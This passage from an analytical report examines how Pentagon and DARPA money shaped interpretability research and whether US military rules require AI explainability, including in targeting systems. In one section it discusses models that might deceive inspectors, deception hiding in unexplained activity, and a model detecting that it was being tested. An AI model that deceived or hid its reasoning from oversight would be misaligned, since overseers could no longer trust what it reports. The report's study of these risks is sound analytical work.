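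The human standard was sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it gave the previous word the most attention in only 42% of them. They suggest checking whether components that supposedly have the same function are interchangeable. Like the trojan experiments, this tests an explanation against the model instead of against an expert's opinion. An auditor would need that kind of test before trusting a fluent description of a detector's internals.

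### What researchers expect interpretability to do for alignment

Amodei makes one of the best-known arguments that alignment needs mechanistic work. If a model might deceive people, its answers are poor evidence of its aims, so researchers need something like a medical scan of its internals. In 2025, Amodei predicted that a reliable scan would probably exist within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the company also planned to use interpretability for commercial advantage, so he is not a neutral judge of the field's prospects. Audits succeeded 58% of the time with the best black-box tool and less often with white-box tools, which is well short of that goal.

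Sceptics doubt that such a scan will ever be reliable enough to rule out deception. FAS names Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) among them, and agrees that a safety strategy also needs other methods. Partial success may not be enough. If inspectors can explain 99% of the truck detector's activity, an attacker needs only the remaining 1%, and a capable model's deception might likewise lie in the part that inspectors can't explain. Supporters can reply that behavioural tests have the same weakness, and that an imperfect inspection is useful if it catches faults that those tests miss.

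This exchange has become less important as researchers have turned to narrower aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence on the change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

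Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what they write. If that continues, black-box tools may lose their advantage in AuditBench.

These changes have brought leading interpretability teams closer to what DARPA asks for in AI Forge, where projects last a year and have to show practical results. But Google DeepMind's team announced its new direction in December 2025, a month before DARPA held its workshop with AI companies and six months before the agency published its research challenges. If more researchers now take up applied interpretability, AI Forge may have encouraged them, but DARPA may also have written its challenges to match a change the companies had already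 made.

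## What papers and acknowledgements show about defence money

Most research papers end by acknowledging their funders. These acknowledgements are the best public evidence of which explanation methods the Pentagon supported. They show that it funded several well-known methods before DARPA's Explainable AI program began, and that one technique DARPA associates with the program appeared before the program's teams had started work.

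### Pentagon money before DARPA's program

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin posted *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the surrogate method LIME, in February 2016. Gunning briefed DARPA's prospective bidders on 11 August that year. His slides included a question similar to the paper's title, "When can I trust you?", so DARPA probably took this way of talking about trust from researchers.

They also tested LIME on people before DARPA made such tests a condition of funding. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label pictures with snow as wolves. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The test had no control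 group, so part of the change may have come from seeing the same pictures twice.

The LIME paper's acknowledgement credits two awards from the Navy's Office of Naval Research and support from TerraSwarm, a research centre in a semiconductor program that DARPA sponsored with an industry body called MARCO. DARPA therefore helped pay for LIME, but not through its Explainable AI program.

Two digits in each award number give the fiscal year, which is 2013 for both awards. One number starts with W911NF, a code for Army awards, so the Army probably paid for part of LIME, although the paper credits the Navy.

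*Grad-CAM* followed in October 2016 and introduced a popular saliency method that combines a network's internal image features, weighted by how much each one affects the score. In one test, its maps showed that a network was telling doctors from nurses by face and hairstyle, because most of the doctors in its training pictures were men. The conference version credits young-investigator awards from the Navy and Army research offices, and two more Navy grants with numbers from 2012 and 2014. These awards also predate DARPA's call, so the Pentagon was already supporting people who worked on explanation, but it may have been backing promising researchers in computer vision and machine learning, whatever they chose to study.

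### From labelled neurons to edited facts

The clearest link between DARPA's program and mechanistic interpretability is the work of David Bau, who was a doctoral student at MIT when the program began. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues labelled individual neurons in image networks by comparing the parts of a picture that activated each neuron with parts that already had labels, such as "window" or "horse". They labelled a neuron a window detector if it responded mainly to windows.

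They then counted these detectors in different networks and found that deeper networks tended to have more. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, greatly reduced the number but hardly changed the network's accuracy (50.5%, against 50.0% without it). They concluded that interpretability was neither necessary for a network to tell things apart nor an obstacle to it. This went against the trade-off that DARPA had just built its program around.

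The network dissection paper appeared in April 2017, a month before DARPA's teams started work, and it does not credit DARPA. But the Pentagon paid for part of the work through Aude Oliva's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship. Widder and colleagues examined this fellowship's call for "blue sky" research. The biographies printed with a later version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and Oliva, 2017), say that Oliva's research covered cognitive science, neuroscience and computer vision. The fellowship may therefore have supported network dissection only because Oliva took an interest in it.

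*DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) lists network dissection among the techniques the program's teams explored. This is accurate, because Raytheon BBN's team included MIT researchers who had worked on the method. But they already had the method when DARPA hired them, so only their later work can be credited to the program.

Bau and colleagues' earlier method, network dissection, could show that a neuron was active when a window was present, but not that it affected how the network handled windows. Their next paper, *GAN Dissection* (2018), tested for such effects in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce realistic pictures. The researchers looked for sets of 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that seemed to control a type of object, and switched them off. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared from generated conference rooms,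 while the tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. When the researchers forced "door" units on, doors appeared in buildings but never in the sky.

They also repaired a network by switching off 20 units that produced visible flaws. This improved a standard measure of picture quality from 43.2 to 27.1 (lower is better), whereas switching off 20 random units made no difference. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time.

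These are causal interventions on a network's internals, and this paper is the first in the series to credit DARPA's Explainable AI program. The paper's stated goal was to open "a window into the internal mechanisms of a GAN", which has little to do with helping an analyst decide whether to trust a label. A program meant for end users thus helped pay for early mechanistic research. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), the next paper in the series, also credits the program.

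The evidence that the work depended on DARPA is weaker. All three MIT papers also credit the same National Science Foundation grant, "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", whose number dates it to 2015. A civilian agency was therefore paying the group to study what networks represent before DARPA issued its call. Without DARPA, the group might have done the GAN experiments more slowly or with fewer people, but it had the idea and another source of money.

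Bau then applied causal methods to language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), usually called ROME after its editing method, traced where a model stores a fact and then changed the fact. An edit could, for example, give Seattle a different landmark, but edits work in one direction only, so this one would not change what the model produces when asked about the Space Needle. ROME changes one fact at a time and was meant for studying how models store knowledge, not for correcting them in practice. A follow-up by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, including Bau, made it possible to edit many facts at once. ROME extended the causal approach that DARPA had helped to fund, whoever paid for ROME itself.

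Haklay and colleagues' experiments on interpretability agents continue this line of research. Of the eight researchers, Antonio Torralba had worked on network dissection and Yonatan Belinkov on the follow-up to ROME. Nine sources funded them, including DARPA's AIQ program, the Army Research Laboratory, the European Research Council and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. AIQ's stated aim is to guarantee what AI systems can do, but this paper is about checking explanations of a model's internal circuits, which is much closer to mechanistic interpretability than AIQ's call for proposals would suggest.

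### Eight papers and their funders

DARPA's Explainable AI program also supported more conventional methods. *RISE* (2018) presents a black-box saliency method that hides random parts of a picture, and its one-sentence acknowledgement credits the program with partial support. Even within this program, the main evidence for the method came from automatic measures rather than users' decisions.

*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) examines SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods. SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs, and when several inputs matter only in combination, it splits their joint effect equally. Suppose a truck detector's score rises by 0.4 only when both the cab and the wheels are visible. SHAP assigns 0.2 to each, just as it would if each added 0.2 on its own.

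Enouen and Liu proved that SHAP cannot distinguish such cases, and proposed checking its explanations by training an additive model, F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), in which each input contributes separately. If the additive model is as accurate as the original, SHAP's explanations are probably trustworthy for that data. In a test with photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary network was right 65.0% of the time and an additive version only 33.2%, so SHAP was leaving out much of what the network did. The Pentagon had funded a warning about a popular method, as the British and American DAIS alliance had done with its study of saliency tests.

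The table gives the funders that each paper acknowledges.

| Paper | Subject | Military funders | Other funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016 | LIME, a surrogate method | Two "ONR awards", and DARPA through TerraSwarm | MARCO, through TerraSwarm |
| *Grad-CAM*, conference version | Saliency maps | Office of Naval Research and Army Research Office | National Science Foundation (NSF), Sloan fellowship, Paul G. Allen Family Foundation, ICTAS, Google, Amazon, NVIDIA |
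| *Network Dissection*, 2017 | Labels for neurons | Vannevar Bush fellowship, with Office of Naval Research money | NSF, MIT Big Data Initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, NVIDIA, Facebook |
| *RISE*, 2018 | Black-box saliency maps | DARPA XAI program | None named |
| *GAN Dissection*, 2018 | Interventions on units | DARPA XAI program | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NSF, NVIDIA |
| *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, 2019 | What image generators leave out | DARPA XAI program | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NSF, Hong Kong's Early Career Scheme, NVIDIA |
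| Enouen and Liu, 2025 | Limits of SHAP | "Department of Defense" | None named |
| Haklay and colleagues, 2026 | Agents that explain circuits | Army Research Laboratory, DARPA AIQ program | Israel Science Foundation, European Research Council, Israel's Council for Higher Education, NSF, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Hyundai, Coefficient Giving |

All eight papers credit the Pentagon, but only three credit DARPA's Explainable AI program. Several already had known links to defence, so the eight are not a random sample and do not show the Pentagon's share of the field. They do show that the Pentagon's influence extended beyond the program and that it was rarely the only funder. Six of the eight also credit a company or an industry body.

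### How acknowledgements can mislead

Extending this table with automated searches would introduce errors. A search for "DARPA" would miss three of the eight papers and would include LIME, which might then be mistaken for a product of the Explainable AI program. Pentagon award numbers normally have 13 characters, but both GAN papers print DARPA's contract number with 12, so a search for the full number would find neither. The Grad-CAM preprint has no acknowledgements between its conclusion and its references, so a tally based on preprints could record no funder for it. The conference version lists many awards to "DB", who is Dhruv Batra, not David Bau.

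Even a correct list of funders would not show how much each one gave. DARPA could have paid for most of a paper or for a few weeks of one student's time, and the acknowledgement would look the same. Researchers may also credit a grant for work that the funder never asked for. Haklay and colleagues are unusually precise in saying that Coefficient Giving supported four of the eight researchers, but they don't say whom the Army and DARPA supported.

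Defence funding for one paper can also indirectly influence another. Ribeiro and colleagues thanked Scott Lundberg for helpful discussions of LIME. A year later, Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, one version of which fits a simple model around a single prediction, much as LIME does. If those discussions helped Lundberg develop SHAP, the Army and Navy awards that supported LIME also contributed a little to SHAP, though no list of grants would show it.

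### Research that companies and philanthropies paid for

Much of the most influential work began inside companies. In 2017, while DARPA's teams were starting, Google researchers published integrated gradients, which improves on simple saliency maps, and TCAV, which measures how much a human-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a network's output. OpenAI researchers wrote the early articles on "circuits", which described how neurons in image networks work together. In 2025, Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace steps such as those from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" in Amodei's example.

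A company that pays its own staff has no grant to acknowledge, so its research barely appears in funding data. Counting only papers that name a funder would therefore overstate the share with Pentagon money, because company papers would drop out of the total. For example, if 30 of 100 papers credited the Pentagon, 30 credited other funders, and 40 came from companies and named no funder, the Pentagon's share would appear to be 50% rather than 30%.

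Military projects now depend heavily on such outside work. Haklay and colleagues cite Anthropic's research when they explain circuits. Their agent runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged its answers. One of the agent's tools is the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activity into guesses about the next word. A blogger called nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. In mechanistic interpretability, defence agencies have recently been adding money to a line of research that companies, universities and independent researchers had already developed.

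The same researchers can receive both defence and philanthropic money, which complicates comparing the two. Belinkov had support from Coefficient Giving for a paper whose acknowledgements also list DARPA and the Army. Dividing such researchers into a military camp and an alignment camp would be a mistake. Both kinds of funder may want the same experiments for checking interpretability tools, though for different reasons.

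### Whether DARPA created the field

Gunning and colleagues wrote that DARPA's explainable AI program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research inside and outside it and provided a foundation for the field. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) similarly credits DARPA's 2021 retrospective with amplifying interest in explainable AI and inspiring widespread research.

Dwiyanti and colleagues found 5,544 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 under the keyword "XAI", about 1,100 a year, and the number was still growing. The journal accepted DARPA's retrospective on 30 November 2021, too late for it to have inspired the papers from 2020 or nearly all those from 2021. The growth must therefore have had another cause, possibly including the program itself. Dwiyanti and colleagues also date the program's launch to 2015, when DARPA was still planning it.

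The larger count, by Suh and colleagues, includes 18,254 papers from roughly a decade, about a quarter of them preprints, but has no breakdown by year. The other count starts in 2020, so neither can show whether growth sped up after DARPA's call in 2016.

Even yearly figures would be misleading if they came from searches for a name. The titles of the papers on LIME, Grad-CAM and network dissection use the terms "explaining", "visual explanations" and "interpretability", but not "XAI" or "explainable AI". If later researchers did similar work under DARPA's name for it, a search for that name would make an existing field look new. Such a search measures the spread of the label, which DARPA most plausibly influenced, and exaggerates the growth of the research.

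Interpretability research began before DARPA's explainable AI programme, so DARPA did not create the field, although it may well have made it grow faster. Ribeiro and colleagues cite work from 1996 on extracting readable decision trees from neural networks, and a 2010 method that explained individual decisions with gradients. Researchers had applied gradient maps to deep image networks by 2013.

The spread of deep learning is the strongest rival explanation for that growth. After a neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, many more researchers began using models they couldn't interpret, and some would have tried to explain those models whatever DARPA did. AI research as a whole was also growing. If explanation papers grew from 100 to 600 a year while all machine learning papers tripled, their share of the total would only have doubled.

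The influence of the European Union's data protection law is harder to separate from DARPA's because the dates are close. The EU adopted the law in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, and it took effect in May 2018, a year after DARPA's teams started. The papers' subjects might help to tell the two causes apart, since the law would encourage work on loans, hiring and other decisions about individuals, while DARPA's call would encourage work on analysts and autonomous systems. But papers don't always fit this division. Dwiyanti and colleagues open with DARPA's goals and then explain a model that detects liver disease.

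### What a fair test would need

Losing bids are seldom public, so researchers would need another way to estimate what would have happened without DARPA. They could match each member of its eleven teams with someone outside the program who had a similar publication record in 2016, including work on explanation, and compare how much each group's output changed. If the funded researchers went from two explanation papers a year to seven, and the matched group from two to five, the estimated effect would be (7 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 2 papers a year.

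Any comparison of funded and unfunded researchers would have to match them closely on prior interest, because DARPA chose people who were already interested in interpretability. Bau, for example, had that interest before the program's teams began, and a simple comparison would credit it to DARPA. The comparison should also classify papers by method instead of by label, recording separately whether each involves user testing, saliency maps or interventions on a model's internals. Otherwise it could miss a change in the kind of research if the number of papers stayed the same.

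The years after 2021, when DARPA's funding ended, would provide a second check. If researchers continued the work with other funders, DARPA may have started a lasting interest or may have funded one that existed anyway. Only the record from before 2017 could help distinguish these two explanations.

The comparison would still tend to underestimate DARPA's effect in one respect, because researchers outside the program read the funded papers, used the code and attended the same conferences. If GAN dissection persuaded some of the matched group to try causal interventions, their output would rise too, and the program's own influence would narrow the gap between the groups.

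## US rules on explainability and what fielded systems provide

The Pentagon has had rules about understanding AI since 2020. Most require people to understand a system, and hardly any require the system to give reasons for what it does. A binding requirement for explanations could have influenced the field more than any grant, because suppliers can't easily ignore a rule their products must meet before the armed forces may use them, while researchers can ignore a funder they don't work for.

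### What the rules required before 2026

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with data sources, methods and design documents that they can audit. For the truck detector, that would mean records of where the training footage came from, who labelled it and how engineers built the network. Unlike Britain's later principle of "understanding", the traceable principle doesn't mention outputs, so an analyst can't cite it to demand a reason for a score of 0.93. The examples that follow "understanding of the technology" are mostly kinds of record, though the phrase could be read generously to cover a network's internal mechanisms.

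In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set six priorities for applying the principles. One was "warfighter trust", which sounds like DARPA's "appropriate trust". The memorandum listed training, testing, live monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback as ways to build that trust. It didn't list explanations, although DARPA had by then spent four years studying them for that purpose.

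The Responsible AI pathway of 2022 divided this agenda into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to different parts of the department. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says their purpose is to develop the tools, processes and resources to apply the principles at each stage of a system's life. One of the first lines the department completed was appointing people to lead the work, which does not in itself make any model easier to explain. The pathway also presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitation and speed up adoption, so speed was part of the argument well before 2026.

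The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, comes closest to a rule on explanation. Designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must use appropriate technology and data that staff can inspect and audit and that are "explainable by relevant personnel". A weapon could comply without displaying any reason for its choice of target, as long as relevant personnel can explain the technology, and the directive doesn't specify how deep that explanation must go. What counts as "appropriate" depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do.

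The directive has separate requirements for the operator's interface, which must be easy for a trained operator to understand, report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Such an interface could show that the weapon is searching and that its sensors work without showing why it picked one vehicle over another.

With a fully autonomous weapon, there may be nobody to read an explanation for each target. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon,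 which may then operate on its own. That person therefore needs to know beforehand how the weapon generally behaves and where it fails. The directive tries to provide this knowledge through training on the system's limits and realistic tests, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Mechanistic interpretability could contribute to that analysis, but the directive doesn't call for it.

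Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before it enters service, unless it falls under an exception, such as the one for defending bases against sudden barrages. The directive lists seven things for them to verify, and covers explainability only through a general check that the AI is consistent with the ethical principles. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This makes error correction a condition of use, whereas DARPA's Explainable AI program treated it as optional. Engineers can meet the condition by retraining a detector on new footage, without finding out what was wrong with it. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

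The directive also exempts systems that aren't weapons. It covers software that identifies or prioritises targets as part of a weapon system, but may not cover a program that suggests targets to analysts at a headquarters. It defines an "operator" as someone who operates a platform or weapon, which leaves out most analysts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, the clause about explainable technologies would apply to much more of the AI it uses in targeting.

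Explanation does not seem to have been a major factor in the last revision, or likely to be one in the next. The 2023 text replaced one from 2012, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it clarified the review process without imposing major new limits. In June 2026 the president ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since.

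### A strategy that puts speed first

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) shifted the emphasis to speed with its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It's unclear whether "alignment" here has its technical meaning or refers to agreement between offices. The memorandum requires suppliers to make their latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Researchers who need a year to understand a model's internals would usually finish after the armed forces had moved on to a newer model.

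The memorandum then redefines responsible AI to require models free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the department's AI, 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion for buying. While the 2020 principles dealt with what people must know and do when they use AI, the new definition deals with a model's answers and its maker's restrictions on use.

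An objectivity benchmark scores answers, so a model can pass it without anyone knowing how it reached them. Such a benchmark can work when there is a right answer, such as whether a vehicle is a truck or a bus. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean in judging an adversary's intentions or recommending which targets to strike first. An account of what the system weighed would be most useful for those questions, which have no answer key, but the strategy doesn't require such an account.

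Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts "responsible AI" among the blockers to be eliminated, though the text is a little less direct and discusses responsible AI separately from its list of blockers. The list does include testing and evaluation, which may matter more for explainability because the older rules relied on testing wherever they didn't require explanations. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. The ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are policies, so the board could arguably waive parts of them, though the directive has its own waiver procedure.

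Explainability formally remains part of Pentagon policy, although the strategy never mentions it. The phrase "interpretable results" appears there only in the description of a deterrence project, where it seems to refer to the effects of putting pressure on an adversary. Hegseth did not repeal the principles or the directive, so the clause in Directive 3000.09 still applies to weapons. But he told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, which puts the Pentagon under orders to revise the directive. Nine months after he gave that instruction, GAO still described responsible AI as the way the department implements its principles.

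The strategy also affects explanations through funding, because an AI system's future funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions. In the truck detector example, a highlight made analysts accept more labels while the team as a whole became slightly less accurate. That highlight would score as an improvement on a measure of use.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, requires AI in all national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but doesn't mention explainability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, this means in practice that a system must be secure, tested before use, monitored while it runs and possible to disconnect. Small Wars Journal (2026) observes that the memorandum keeps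 its predecessor's language on human accountability but drops the layers of review before deployment. Kane and Chaudhry add that it doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct funding to assurance.

One of the definitions does refer to a model's internals: steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. Developers can do this by training a model further, without understanding what changed. But agencies must also prioritize research on steerability and controllability, and researchers who control models by altering their activations could reasonably seek funding under that priority. The White House had named interpretability as a research goal in the 2025 plan that led to AI Forge, so it remains part of research policy, although the standard for systems in use no longer includes it.

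Even a clear rule on explanations would be hard to enforce. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and the ones GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. GAO found that the AI office had problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that it define roles in its responsible AI forum and decide how often the forum meets. The armed services and agencies must find their own people and resources for the lines of effort they carry out. The AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it lower in the hierarchy, under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The same undersecretary now runs the Barrier Removal Board, and so supervises both the office that oversees responsible AI and the board that can waive its requirements.

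The most specific demand is in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records would mainly help investigators, like the tribunal that Tomsett and colleagues imagined. It's less clear what counts as the "logic" of a neural network. A log could show that the truck detector received a certain frame, scored it at 0.93 and reported every score above 0.5, without showing whether the network had recognised the truck or the dirt road. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

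The table compares what each document asks for.

| Document | Reasons for outputs | Records of development | Account of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Traceable" principle, 2020 | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Responsible AI pathway, 2022 | Left to the tools that offices develop | Tools and processes for applying the principles | Left to the tools that offices develop |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No, but personnel must be able to explain the technology | Yes | Not specified |
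| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | No, only scores for objectivity | Only documents for connecting components | No |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | No | Not specified | No, though steerability concerns internal behaviour |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Records of target selection data and logic | Not specified | Unclear |

### What users of targeting systems see

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, began in 2017, three years before the ethical principles. GAO says its software finds and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project, combines data from many sensors to detect objects in real time.

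In a 2024 Bloomberg report on the US Army's use of Maven, Katrina Manson described a screen on which yellow boxes marked possible targets and blue boxes marked friendly forces or places that the Army must not strike. A box shows the analyst where the software found something. For a tank in the open, looking at the image inside the box may provide better evidence than any explanation of the network. One operator told Manson that Maven made it possible to approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds.

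Much less is public about Claude's role in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They warn that operators may defer too much to language models because the recommendations are fluent and include exact coordinates and ranked targets. But they don't describe what users saw on screen, so it's unclear whether recommendations came with the intelligence behind them, a confidence score or a written reason.

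The pace of the campaign doesn't show whether reviewers examined each target seriously or only glanced at it, unless we also know how many reviewers there were. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, from a book on Project Maven. At that rate, the same 50 teams would have about 14 minutes per target.

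The most detailed claims about review times concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported on them for +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, relying mostly on anonymous intelligence sources. One of the systems, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. One source said that staff worked quickly from a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth, but the report did not give a typical review time.

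According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked up to 37,000. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. They didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen the person. They also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. An officer could tell from a rating of 90 how strongly a person matched the pattern, but not whether the match came from meeting a commander or from having inherited a militant's phone.

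The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. It has described Gospel as a tool that gives recommendations to analysts, who make their own identification. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the reviewer actually looked at the evidence behind a recommendation, which is the most important fact here. Outsiders can't settle this from anonymous testimony and official statements, though officers could have neglected a written rule to verify targets when under pressure.

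### Whether explanation was ever a condition of use

One reading is that explainability was never a binding condition, and the American texts support it fairly well. None of the rules in force requires a system to give reasons for an output, and the officials who approve autonomous weapons don't have to check whether it does. Maven was in development before any of these rules existed. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was over the limits the company placed on Claude's use, not over whether anyone could explain Claude's recommendations.

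The rules require documentation, operator training and testing for weapons, and they may have led officials to send designs back for reasons they never made public. But a supplier could meet all of these requirements with a model that nobody can explain.

Armed forces arguably do meet the need for explanation, by showing people the evidence for a recommendation without showing how the model works. Suppose a program suggests that a building is a weapons store, and links to two drone images, an intercepted call and an informant's report. An analyst who opens all four can judge whether the building is a lawful target without knowing anything about the program. The links help more with that decision than a perfectly faithful account of the network's calculations would, because they provide evidence about the building. They also let the analyst notice if a language model has invented a source.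 This approach fits the traceable principle's requirement for auditable data sources, and the Israeli military says its analysts do roughly the same.

However, the evidence shown for a recommendation may not be what caused it. The program might have ranked the building highly because it stands on a dirt road, then found documents to match. It may also select evidence badly. Out of forty reports on the building, it could show the four that mention weapons and omit ten that say a clinic has moved in. All four would be genuine, so even a careful analyst might approve the strike. The links also would not expose a trojan that kept certain buildings off the list, because analysts review only the recommendations they receive.

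Reading the evidence also takes time. If each of the four items takes a minute to open and understand, an analyst can review 15 buildings an hour, not 80. Reviewing 80 an hour leaves 45 seconds for each, so showing the sources does little to help the analyst check a target unless it is obvious from a single image. The second reading therefore describes good practice where reviewers have several minutes per target, but no American rule discussed here sets a minimum time or requires a reviewer to open the sources.

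The first reading describes the rules more accurately, and the second better describes how a conscientious commander might work within them. Neither gives a supplier much reason to study a model's internal mechanisms. To link each recommendation to its sources, a company needs good search and careful record-keeping, and it can build both around a model that it can access only through inputs and outputs.

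## How procurement affects which methods get developed

A contract can influence a supplier even where no rule requires explanations, because the supplier wants to pass the buyer's tests and win the next order. Officials can easily see whether an explanation display runs, looks clear and pleases analysts, but finding out whether it describes what caused the model's output takes experiments on the model. Economists have a theory of what suppliers tend to do in this situation, and the Pentagon's published requests to small companies provide a rough test of it.

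### Why suppliers neglect what buyers can't measure

When people divide their time among several tasks, rewarding them for one task takes time away from the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills tested. The critics can be right in the paper's model, where the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores test scores.

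Suppose a company is building an explanation tool for the truck detector and has 10 units of effort to divide between presentation (p) and faithfulness (f). The figures are invented. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so every extra unit helps less than the one before. The Army's acceptance test gives presentation a weight of 0.8 and faithfulness a weight of 0.2, so the company tries to maximise

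S = 0.8√p + 0.2√f, where p + f = 10.

At the best split, moving a little effort from one task to the other makes no difference to the score. This happens when 0.8/√p = 0.2/√f, or p = 16f. The company therefore spends about 9.4 units on presentation and 0.6 on faithfulness. The table shows the best split for other weights.

| Weight on presentation / faithfulness | Effort on presentation | Effort on faithfulness | Quality of presentation | Quality of faithfulness |
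|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.91 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 3.07 | 0.77 |
| 1.0 / 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

The company puts sixteen times as much effort into a quality with four times the weight. Even an honest company would do this, because dividing its effort equally would score 2.24 on the Army's test, while a rival that followed the weights would score 2.61 and probably win the contract. But small changes to the weights also help a lot, since raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.3 more than doubles the effort spent on it.

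The example assumes that the company cares only about its score and that effort on one task never helps the other. But engineers may take pride in getting explanations right, and the company may fear blame after an accident. Experiments on a model can also reveal a simpler account of what it does, which improves the display. These factors would weaken the result but not reverse it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests that an employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and give another worker the rest, with weaker rewards. The Army could pay one company by results for the display and pay a separate group for its time to check whether the explanations are faithful. DARPA's AIQ program already separates the people who develop guarantees from those who test them.

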